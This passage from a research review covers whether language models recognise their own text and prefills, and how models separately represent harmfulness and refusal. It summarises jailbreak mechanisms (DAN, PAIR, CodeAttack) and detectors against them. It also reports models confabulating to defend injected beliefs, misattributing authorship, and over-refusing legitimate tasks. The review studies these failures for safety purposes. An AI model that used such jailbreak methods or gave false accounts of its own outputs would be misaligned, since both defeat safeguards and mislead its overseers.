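Li and colleagues' test cannot show whether a model recognises text it generated, and earlier results on this question conflict. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues found that several models could identify their own summaries without training for the task. Ackerman and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could recognise its own writing after training as an assistant, while the base model did poorly. They could also make the model claim or deny authorship by steering it along a direction they had found. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it.

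A fair test of self-recognition has to detect models that claim every text as their own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used 100 texts from each of ten models, asked every model whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts, and recorded how often each model said "yes" overall. It reported an "incapability" of self-recognition.

A model may still react differently to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

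*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy *H* is summed over every possible next token and is close to zero when the model is almost sure of one of them. Five older open models each read answers to the same 20 questions, including their own answers. Every model was more certain while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. In Llama 3.1 70B, putting text under the assistant tag also lowered entropy, whoever had written the text, so role and authorship had separate effects. The base version's entropy was no different on the tuned version's answers than on other text, and formatting had only a small effect on it.

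Training seems to link the two effects at first and then separate them. G. and Lindsey examined OLMo 3 32B at several stages of training. After training on example answers, the model was more certain about its own text only under the assistant tag. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the effect also appeared under the user tag and without any tags.

The simplest explanation is that a model's own text is predictable to that model. G. and Lindsey tested this by adding single tokens to a fixed text and measuring how the entropy changed:

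Δ*H* ÷ *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) ÷ *H* + *β*

Here *S* is the surprisal of the added token and *H* is the entropy before it. The model became less certain after a token that was more surprising than expected, and steering along internal directions for surprise also made it less certain. The constant *β* was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chats, where the model became more certain after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

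A model can react to how surprising a text is without any record of who wrote it, because other people's clichés are predictable too. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares its classifier, which uses a model's internal states, with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is on average. A classifier has to outperform perplexity before its results can count as evidence of anything more than predictability.

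### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

Prefills allow a stricter test because the text is under the assistant tag but the model did not choose it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then wrote a random word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

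The result changed when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's internal states while it read the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept to control for the disturbance itself. Injecting "bread" after the prefill did not have a similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it to a lesser degree.

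Lindsey concludes that these models check an answer against what they had been about to say. This check need not involve general self-knowledge. Lindsey suggests that a few attention heads could compare the word in the answer with the model's earlier prediction and register a mismatch. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best just over halfway through the layers, while detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

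An even simpler possibility is that the injection, which took place over the words of the sentence, made the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer to the question, whatever the model had intended. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, which shows that the injection had not erased the words, but it could still have changed what they seemed to mean.

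G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism without adding an artificial concept. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they began its answer with "Haggis is". When asked, the model usually reported that someone had prefilled its answer. They then replaced its stored states for the user's request with those from another request, "Describe haggis". Across five topics, this reduced the probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

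Conversely, replacing the stored states could make the model report a prefill when it had freely chosen a food. The researchers produced these false reports in all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore worked out the source when asked, as the source-monitoring framework says people do, rather than labelling the text as foreign while processing it. Replacing only the part of the information that lay along the directions for surprise left the verdict unchanged. Models thus seem to use different mechanisms to react to their own text and to report on it.

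G. and Lindsey describe the stored states as the model's intention. But states from "Describe haggis" also contain a request for haggis, so the model may only have checked whether the answer fitted the request. Researchers could test between these explanations by keeping the request the same and changing only which food the model was about to choose.

### Reality-monitoring tests on models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a word-pair task that psychologists use with people and tests six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to generate a related word. It then judged whether the second word had been given to it or it had generated the word itself.

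When the question followed immediately, all six models correctly identified every word they had produced. They were less reliable on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B was right in at least 94% of cases, but the smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, was right in only 48% when the questions came in separate turns. Even when it had copied the word correctly, it was right only 54% of the time. Its perfect score on its own words therefore reflects a tendency to claim words as its own, as well as any ability to recognise them.

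In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Their accuracy on their own words fell to 47.6%, compared with 66.4% on supplied words. Half of the conversations included feedback on whether each answer was right, and accuracy in those was about 57% for both kinds of word. Without feedback, it was 38.5% for the models' own words and 76.3% for supplied words.

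These averages mostly reflect a preference for one answer. A model that always says "from outside" scores 0% on its own words and 100% on supplied ones without distinguishing anything. One version of Gemma came close to this: without feedback, it got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. Ranjan and colleagues therefore also calculated a measure that allows for such preferences:

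*d*′ = *z*(share of own words that the model claims) − *z*(share of supplied words that it claims)

The function *z* converts a share to units of the normal distribution, and a *d*′ of zero means the model cannot tell the sources apart. Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. People show the same preference for outside sources but still score above chance. Feedback led Gemma 3 12B to give the wrong answer systematically, with a *d*′ of −0.95 in the shorter conversations.

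Two things other than forgetting could explain the errors, since a delay does not make text fade from a model's context. First, the models had to write out the supplied words as well as their own, so both appeared in assistant messages. The role tag alone could not distinguish them, and a model had to check whether the user had supplied the word first. Second, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the default of Ollama, the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that length, the earliest pairs were no longer in the input, and the models could only guess. Repeating the test with a longer context would show whether this happened.

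The results provide little evidence about larger or newer models, but they show that a perfect score on an immediate question is a poor predictor of how a model will perform in a long conversation.

### Noticing a foreign text and standing by it

A model can notice that somebody else wrote its answer and still continue in the same direction, or it can abandon the answer without noticing anything about its source. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They gave models harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

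When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they were, and never labelled its own text as foreign. With more explicit prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into a visible block of reasoning in its answer, which was used because users cannot edit the model's real reasoning.

Noticing an insertion and abandoning it often came apart:

| Where the inserted text was | Noticed it but followed it | Did not notice it but abandoned it |
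|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Noticing inserted reasoning and abandoning it also depended on different cues. When the researchers had another model reword the inserted reasoning, Claude models noticed it much more often, so style helps them judge who generated a text. The rewording did not consistently make them more likely to abandon the reasoning. That depended most on whether the reasoning argued against the model's usual choice.

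In more realistic conversations, other cues misled the models. Some were more likely to say they had written a record of a programming task if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the task records, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden tags that the testing software had accidentally inserted, and removing the tags changed its answers. When Wang and colleagues only asked the models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 occasionally did.

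Harmful prefills make the source even harder to test, because a model may disown an answer simply because it disapproves of it. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to make ten open models answer requests that they would normally refuse, then asked whether they had meant to say that. The models still claimed an average of 25.3% of these answers as intended. To allow for models that claim everything, the researchers calculated a recognition gap:

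gap = *P*(claims an ordinary answer) − *P*(claims a prefilled answer)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had almost no gap, or claimed the prefilled answers more often than the ordinary ones.

When the models disowned an answer, their explanation was mostly that it was unsafe or that they should have refused. Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from six models, and the gap almost disappeared. Removing a random direction also reduced the gap in most cases, so refusal may not be the only factor. But these models seem to disown harmful answers largely because of the content, not because they detect that somebody else began the answer.

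The models' answers also depend on how the question is worded. Three of the Qwen3 models almost always answered no when asked whether anyone had tampered with their answer, with or without a prefill. These included Qwen3-14B, which had the largest gap on the question about intention. Training the models to answer the intention question correctly did not help them detect tampering, and it made most of them more likely to comply with harmful prefills.

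*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) separates noticing an edit from recognising the author more carefully, since a model could do either without the other. Models look for changes either in finished reasoning or while they are still reasoning. In a further condition, they receive reasoning that another model wrote.

A model that doesn't notice it has been altered may attribute the effects to someone else. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers edited models to hold a false belief about which topic the user had requested. The models' reasoning showed no sign of a conflict unless they were warned. When warned, they often noticed that there were two topics but still wrote about the wrong one. They explained the discrepancy by saying that the user had changed their mind or corrected the request.

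## Recognising harmful content and refusing a request

Nguyen and colleagues found that models disown harmful prefills largely because of what the prefills contain. Models also usually refuse when a user asks for harmful content, but refusal concerns compliance, whereas recognising that a request is harmful is a judgement and so closer to belief. A model could recognise the harm and comply anyway, or refuse a request it has judged harmless. If separate internal states represent the judgement and the refusal, a model can recognise harmful content without that determining its response.

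### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat template adds after the user's message. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

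*r* = mean(*h*, harmful instructions) − mean(*h*, harmless instructions)

The researchers calculated this difference at every layer and template token, then chose one direction for each model. In all 13 models, changing the internal states along this direction changed whether the model refused.

It was less clear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and typically answered the harmless ones, so the two averages differ in harmfulness as well as in refusal. After such a change, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The change may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then generate a typical reason for refusing.

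Later work makes the second reading plausible. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B along the direction from neutral to harmful content while the model was refusing requests about itself. The model still refused, but it replaced phrases such as "as a language model" with statements about harm. Words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when the model was steered equally strongly in a random direction. A refusal that mentions harm is therefore weak evidence that the model judged the request harmful.

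Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because they lack an ability or the request is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or vague requests. But steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, so they seem to share a core.

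### Requests that models get wrong

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found both kinds among the models' mistakes. They sorted plain requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

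The researchers compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. Only the closing tokens of the chat template come after the request, so the model has already received the entire request at both positions. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the closing tokens were missing, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

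The two groups that the model handled correctly served as reference points. A simple score shows which of them a new state *h* resembles more:

score = similarity(*h*, refused harmful requests) − similarity(*h*, accepted harmless requests)

The two groups of mistakes changed sides between the two positions:

| Group | At the last token of the request, closer to | At the last token of the prompt, closer to |
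|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the states therefore group by harmfulness, and at the end of the prompt they group by what the model is about to do. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examined neighbouring tokens, but the states grouped both groups of mistakes by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the request.

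The researchers point out another possible explanation for the second column. The states at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, but a model that accepts a harmful request may have misjudged it as harmless by then. Grouping alone cannot rule this out, so they also used steering.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, again as a difference of averages. In Llama 2, it was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a cosine of only about 0.1. But steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To show that the directions do different things, the researchers needed a task where recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers.

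In the reply inversion task, they put the request inside a question: could this prompt cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should now give an answer that sounds like agreement. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request in the question | Without steering | Steering that changes the harmfulness judgement | Steering towards refusal |
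|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction made models refuse ordinary requests, but here it made them say "Certainly". A direction that only promoted particular words could not do both, so this is good evidence that it represents a judgement about the request. The refusal direction led to "No" in both rows, even where that answer means that making a bomb is harmless.

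A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected to calling these answers refusals, because a model that replies "No" to a yes-or-no question has answered it. Refusing would mean declining to answer. If so, the refusal direction did not produce a refusal in the experiment and may be misnamed.

The authors replied that "refusal" was mainly a functional description. They thought that models learn in training to use certain words when they refuse, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce those words. They agreed that it was an interesting question whether models also represent the more abstract idea of declining to answer. If the prompt did not ask for "No" or "Certainly", they expected mixed results, where the model might ignore the question and decline in some cases but still answer with something like "No" in others.

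The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction. It weakens the claim about compliance, because the refusal direction now looks like the output features that Arad and colleagues described, which promote particular words. A state that promotes "No" and "Sorry" usually accompanies a decision not to comply, but the experiment does not show that this state is the decision itself.

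### Using the harmfulness signal as a detector

If models recognise harmful requests that they go on to accept, software can detect that recognition in their internal states. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by whether the model's internal state at the last request token is closer to the group of states for harmful requests or the group for harmless ones. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The signal that Latent Guard uses also remained largely unchanged after training that taught the models to accept harmful instructions.

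Detectors of this kind have since improved. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) presents SIREN, which combines signals from several layers and outperforms open guard models while using 250 times fewer trained parameters.

A good detector could still rely on vocabulary, since harmful and harmless requests usually contain different words. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that directions can exploit such cues, making scores on familiar kinds of prompts misleading. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controls for this with a version of XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. A probe that used only surface features scored an AUC of 0.54 on it, close to chance. Probes on the internal states of Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture from most models, still separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. These probes therefore detect more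 than wording, but they have not been shown to distinguish a harmful request from harmful text inside a harmless one.

### What a refusal depends on

Other follow-ups from 2026 suggest that models learn to recognise harm before they learn to refuse. According to *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), probes can read harmfulness from base models. In the finished assistants, the small neural network in each layer (the MLP) contributes more to refusal than it does in base models, and its contribution is more specific to harmful prompts.

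Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced how directions for moral content and refusal develop in OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes versions from many stages of training. A set of directions for moral content reached almost its final form during the first stage, training on general text, with a cosine of 0.999. Later training as an assistant rotated these directions by about 40 degrees but did not replace them. The refusal direction was largely new, as its closest counterpart in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with it.

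Reblitz-Richardson then tested which moral directions affect refusal. The test swapped progressively larger parts of the internal states between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs, and measured how far the model's moral judgements and refusals changed. The judgements changed more as the swap included more moral directions, but the effect on refusals stopped growing after a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of the influence on refusal came from outside the moral directions.

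The result may not generalise. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals depended on broad moral content, and the evidence for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive. In gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, refusals depended on harm, but the written reasoning could make the model more or less likely to refuse.

Recognition does not always lead to refusal either. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that strengthening the harm signal in Llama 3.1 on ambiguous prompts rarely made it refuse. In 90.5% of cases, it wrote negative content with a warning. Zhao and colleagues did obtain refusals by strengthening the same kind of signal, but they used instructions, which may explain the difference. In *Knowing without Acting*, a stronger harm signal also led to refusals when the prompt was an instruction, whereas it made stories darker. A model that has to write a story apparently treats harm as subject matter, as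 one would expect if it distinguishes handling harmful content from doing something harmful.

### Recognising harm while writing it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis from requests to answers. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each answer, then computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and a refusal direction from the difference between refusals and harmful answers. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each direction was similar to its counterpart for requests, but the harmfulness directions were almost at right angles to the refusal directions. In a middle layer, all four directions were similar. The researchers found the same structure in five model families.

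They used the four directions to examine successful jailbreaks of three types:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

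The results for the DAN jailbreak are consistent with a model that recognises harm and complies anyway. PAIR and CodeAttack seem to work by hiding the harm in the request, and the model's internal signal of harm returns only once it is writing its response. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful.

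However, the answers contain harmful text, and the new harmfulness direction separates harmful text from harmless text. It would respond the same way if the model were reading harmful text written by someone else. Some deception probes have the same problem, because they respond to text about deception as well as to deceiving. To show that the model recognises its own conduct, researchers would have to compare an answer that gives dangerous advice with one that quotes the same advice to warn against it.

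The refusal signal is even harder to interpret. It was active before the model answered in successful PAIR attacks, and it was strong during the answers to both PAIR and DAN, even though the model complied every time. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal during the answer comes too late to change it. This doesn't explain why the signal was already active before the PAIR answers. Either something else can override the refusal direction, or the direction does not simply track whether the model is about to refuse.

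HARC is also the name of the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, which ties the two signals together. On a harmful prompt, training minimises this loss:

loss = max(0, *m* − *p*harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*refusal)

Each *p* is the cosine between the model's state and one of the directions, and the loss is zero only when both cosines exceed the margin *m*. On harmless prompts, training penalises either cosine if it is positive. Another part of the loss applies the same rule to the answers. The method cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the originals.

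Tying refusal to recognising harmful content is useful if the harmfulness signal reflects what the user wants done. If it reflects any harmful text in the prompt, a model could learn to refuse to translate a threat for the person who received it.

### Crossing the content with the task

The experiments on harmfulness directions mostly compare harmful requests with harmless ones. In such data, the harmful tasks all involve harmful content and the harmless tasks do not, so the direction could track either the content or the task. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, mentions a dangerous subject and also asks for help with it. This ambiguity matters for the distinction between processing and endorsing because a harmless task can involve harmful content. A model that translates a threat has to process the threat, but it isn't threatening anyone.

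Researchers can separate the two by crossing them. Suppose that a user supplies either a shop notice or a death threat and asks the model either to say whether the message is a threat or to rewrite it as a more frightening threat. Both requests contain the word "threat", so that word can't reveal which task is harmful. The possible hypotheses make different predictions for the harmfulness signal at the end of the request:

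| Task and text | If the signal tracks content | If it tracks the task | If it tracks both | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the shop notice is a threat | Low | Low | Low | No |
| Say whether the death threat is a threat | High | Low | Medium | No |
| Rewrite the shop notice as a threat | Low | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewrite the death threat to be more frightening | High | High | High | Yes |

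A simple model shows why the usual comparison is not enough. Let *C* be 1 if the content is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be the same for the task:

signal = *m* + *aC* + *bT* + *cCT*

The usual comparison, the last row minus the first, gives *a* + *b* + *c*, which could be large because of the content, the task or their combination. The second row minus the first gives *a*, the effect of content alone. The third minus the first gives *b*, the effect of the task alone. Subtracting *a* and *b* from the total leaves *c*, the effect of combining content and task.

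The same experiment should measure the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The clearest sign that a model separates processing from compliance would be a harmfulness signal with a large *a* and a refusal signal that depends only on the task. The model would then represent the death threat as harmful but be no closer to refusing to classify it. If the refusal signal also had a large *a*, harmful text would push the model towards refusing, whatever the task.

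The position and content of the quoted message could both distort the results. If the message comes at the end of the request, the last token belongs to the message, and its state may reflect the content for that reason alone, so half of the prompts should put the message first. The content matters because some texts are harmful to translate, unlike a threat translated so that its recipient can understand it. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) gives the example of translating a bomb-making guide into French, where the task only transforms existing text but the output is dangerous because someone could use it.

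### Experiments that vary the task

No study in this literature has tested all four cells and measured both signals. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a paper on how language technology handles language about language, lists tracing use and mention to internal representations as future research.

The closest experiment is by Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They put harmless, alarming and harmful texts into up to twelve tasks, with 3,725 prompts in total, and studied Llama 3.1 8B in most detail. Their subject is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. An example is refusing to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". The rate depended strongly on the task:

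| Task | Prompts | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | 49 | 36.7% |
| Analysing sentiment | 47 | 27.7% |
| Listing keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the letters | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 0.5% |
| Deciphering a text | 60 | 0% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 30 | 0% |

The model refused more often in tasks that depend on what the text means, so harmful-sounding text is evidently not enough for a refusal. Refusing in order to avoid repeating harmful words would not explain this pattern, because shuffling the words repeats all of them, while a sentiment analysis consists of a single word such as "negative". But some of the variation may come from the texts, because the sets of prompts differed in size and did not all contain the same texts.

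Internal states also grouped by task. Maskey and colleagues measured how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1. At layer 12, grouping by task scored 0.45, while grouping requests within a task by whether the model refused or answered them never scored above 0.17. A wrongly refused translation lay among the other translations, not among the refused harmful requests. This counts against the idea that alarming content makes the model represent a harmless request like a harmful one.

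This evidence is limited because every prompt in a task began with the same words. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Another probe separated wrong refusals from correct ones almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that it may have relied on differences between the source datasets. The directions for wrong and correct refusals also differed mainly in Llama, where their cosine similarity was 0.67, compared with 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B.

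The study lacks harmful tasks applied to harmless texts, which the full design includes. It recorded states only at the final token, so it cannot show whether the model represented the wrongly refused requests as harmless at the end of the request, as Zhao and colleagues' results would predict.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights that models rely on to produce harmful answers. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so producing harmful content and reasoning about it use partly different weights. The altered models also began to refuse some requests to detect or explain harm, which suggests that refusing is a fallback when a model cannot answer.

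### When harmless tasks contain harmful texts

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested the same combination of harmful content and a harmless task on a larger scale. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts combined with nine harmless tasks, and an automatic filter from OpenAI classified each output as harmful or not. Averaged over the models, the share of harmful outputs was 51.2% for translation, 40.0% for summaries and 31.9% for polishing the text. It was only 7.1% when the models wrote their own posts on the same topic.

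The average over all tasks varied widely between models, at 4.3% for Llama 3, 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. The last two date from late 2025, so newer models do not necessarily refuse more in this situation. Harmful outputs also varied with the subject of the text, occurring on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks for texts with graphic violence but only 0.9 for hateful texts.

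Chu and colleagues regard these outputs as failures, citing a professional code under which translators must refuse material that could harm the public, such as texts about weapons production. Maskey and colleagues, by contrast, count a refusal to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" as an error. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Maskey and colleagues' example is a question that reveals nothing about how to make the gas, while Chu and colleagues' texts are answers of about 311 tokens that may contain usable information.

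Their measure also can't show whether the model recognised the harm, because a faithful translation of a harmful text is itself harmful and the filter flags it either way. When Chu and colleagues told the models to check the text for safety before translating it, harmful outputs fell substantially, which suggests that models often can recognise the harm. Dong and colleagues' reminder about planted instructions worked in a similar way. In both cases the models seem to have had the information but did not use it without being prompted to.

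### Filters that flag people who quote hate

Moderation systems face the same problem from the reader's side. They have to flag a hateful post but not a reply that repeats its words to reject them. Besides GPT-4, Gligorić and colleagues tested several filters that platforms and researchers use. Comparing the share of each kind of post that a filter flags shows how far it reacts to the words alone:

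| Filter | Harmful posts flagged | Replies to them flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hate: ToxiGen HateBERT | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Hate: Perspective, toxicity score | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| Hate: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| Hate: GPT-4 | 80.0% | 8.9% |
| Misinformation: RoBERTa fake news | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Misinformation: GPT-4 | 92.0% | 10.2% |

ToxiGen HateBERT and the fake-news filter flagged replies slightly more often than the posts being answered, so they did not distinguish the two on this test. The language models did much better, and prompts that explained the difference between using and mentioning words reduced their errors further.

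Newer studies still find errors of this type. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services flagged both neutral mentions of minority groups and non-hateful uses of slurs. The services also let through some hateful comments as neutral descriptions or replies to hate. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) concludes that language models still rely on specific words when they classify hate speech. Telling a model that a statement can be offensive without being hateful improved its results.

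Chat models can also obstruct moderation by refusing to handle the material. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models refused more often when the posts were more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) used Llama 3 to translate posts into English so that an English filter could check them. The model refused to translate some of the toxic posts, so those never reached the filter. A version trained further on translation refused less often in every language.

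## Measuring which parts of the context an answer depends on

Context attribution finds which parts of the supplied text caused a given statement in the output. An output can depend on text the model doesn't agree with, as a translation does when the model disagrees with the original. The method is mainly relevant to belief, because a claim in a document can't change what a model treats as true without influencing the model. Some of the results also concern whether models follow commands planted in the text.

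Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish text that causes a model's statement from text that supports it. Suppose an article says that a vaccine failed in 40 of the 400 people in a trial, and a model misreads this and writes that it failed in 400. The article's sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. Conversely, if a model writes from memory that Paris is the capital of France, an article that mentions this supports the statement but may have played no part in producing it. Developers usually judge the citations in a chatbot's answer by whether they support it, whereas context attribution aims to identify the text that caused it.

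### Deleting random sets of sentences

ContextCite relies on a simple idea: if a sentence caused a response, deleting it should make the response less likely. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset, so that each source has an even chance of remaining. A list *v* records a 1 for each source that remains and a 0 for each deleted one.
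3. Run the original response through the model with the shortened context, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The result, *f*(*v*), is the probability that the model would have written the same response.
4. Convert this probability to log-odds, and repeat the process for 32 to 256 random subsets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of remaining sources:

log( *f*(*v*) ÷ (1 − *f*(*v*)) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₔ*v*ₔ

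The weight *w* of each source is its attribution score. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Researchers attribute a single sentence of the response by using the probability of that sentence given the part of the response before it.

A context may contain more sources than there are deletions to learn from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sources usually matter for a given statement, so they fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

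average of (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₔ|)

In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to find which two of the 98 sentences were mainly responsible for a response.

Random subsets also help when sources repeat each other. In an invented example, two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the response are 2 if either remains and −2 if both are gone. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the log-odds, so both would score zero. But across random subsets, the log-odds average 2 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent. The linear model therefore gives each sentence a weight of about 2.

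Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering question answering and news summaries. They measured how far the log-probability of a response fell when they deleted its highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores ranked new random deletions by their effect. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed alternatives that included deleting one source at a time and averaging the model's attention to each source. Averaging attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi.

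Both measures define influence as the effect of deletion. They show that ContextCite estimates this effect well, but they can't show whether the effect captures everything people mean when they say a model used a text.

### Faster methods

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every response it explains. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, moved most of this cost to a single training stage. Their method, AT2, scores a source by the attention it receives while the model writes the response, with a learned weight θ for each attention head:

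score of source *i* = Σ θ(head) × attention from that head to source *i*

The weights matter because some heads attend to the passages the model draws on, while others attend to apparently unrelated text. The researchers learned the weights from 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. Attributing a new response then took less than half as long as one run of the model. The scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a new linear model to many deletions for each response.

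Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, kept the deletions but dropped the linear model. They delete each sentence once and compare the model's predictions with and without it at every token of the response. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

score of sentence *i* = Σ JSD( predictions with the full context, predictions without sentence *i* )

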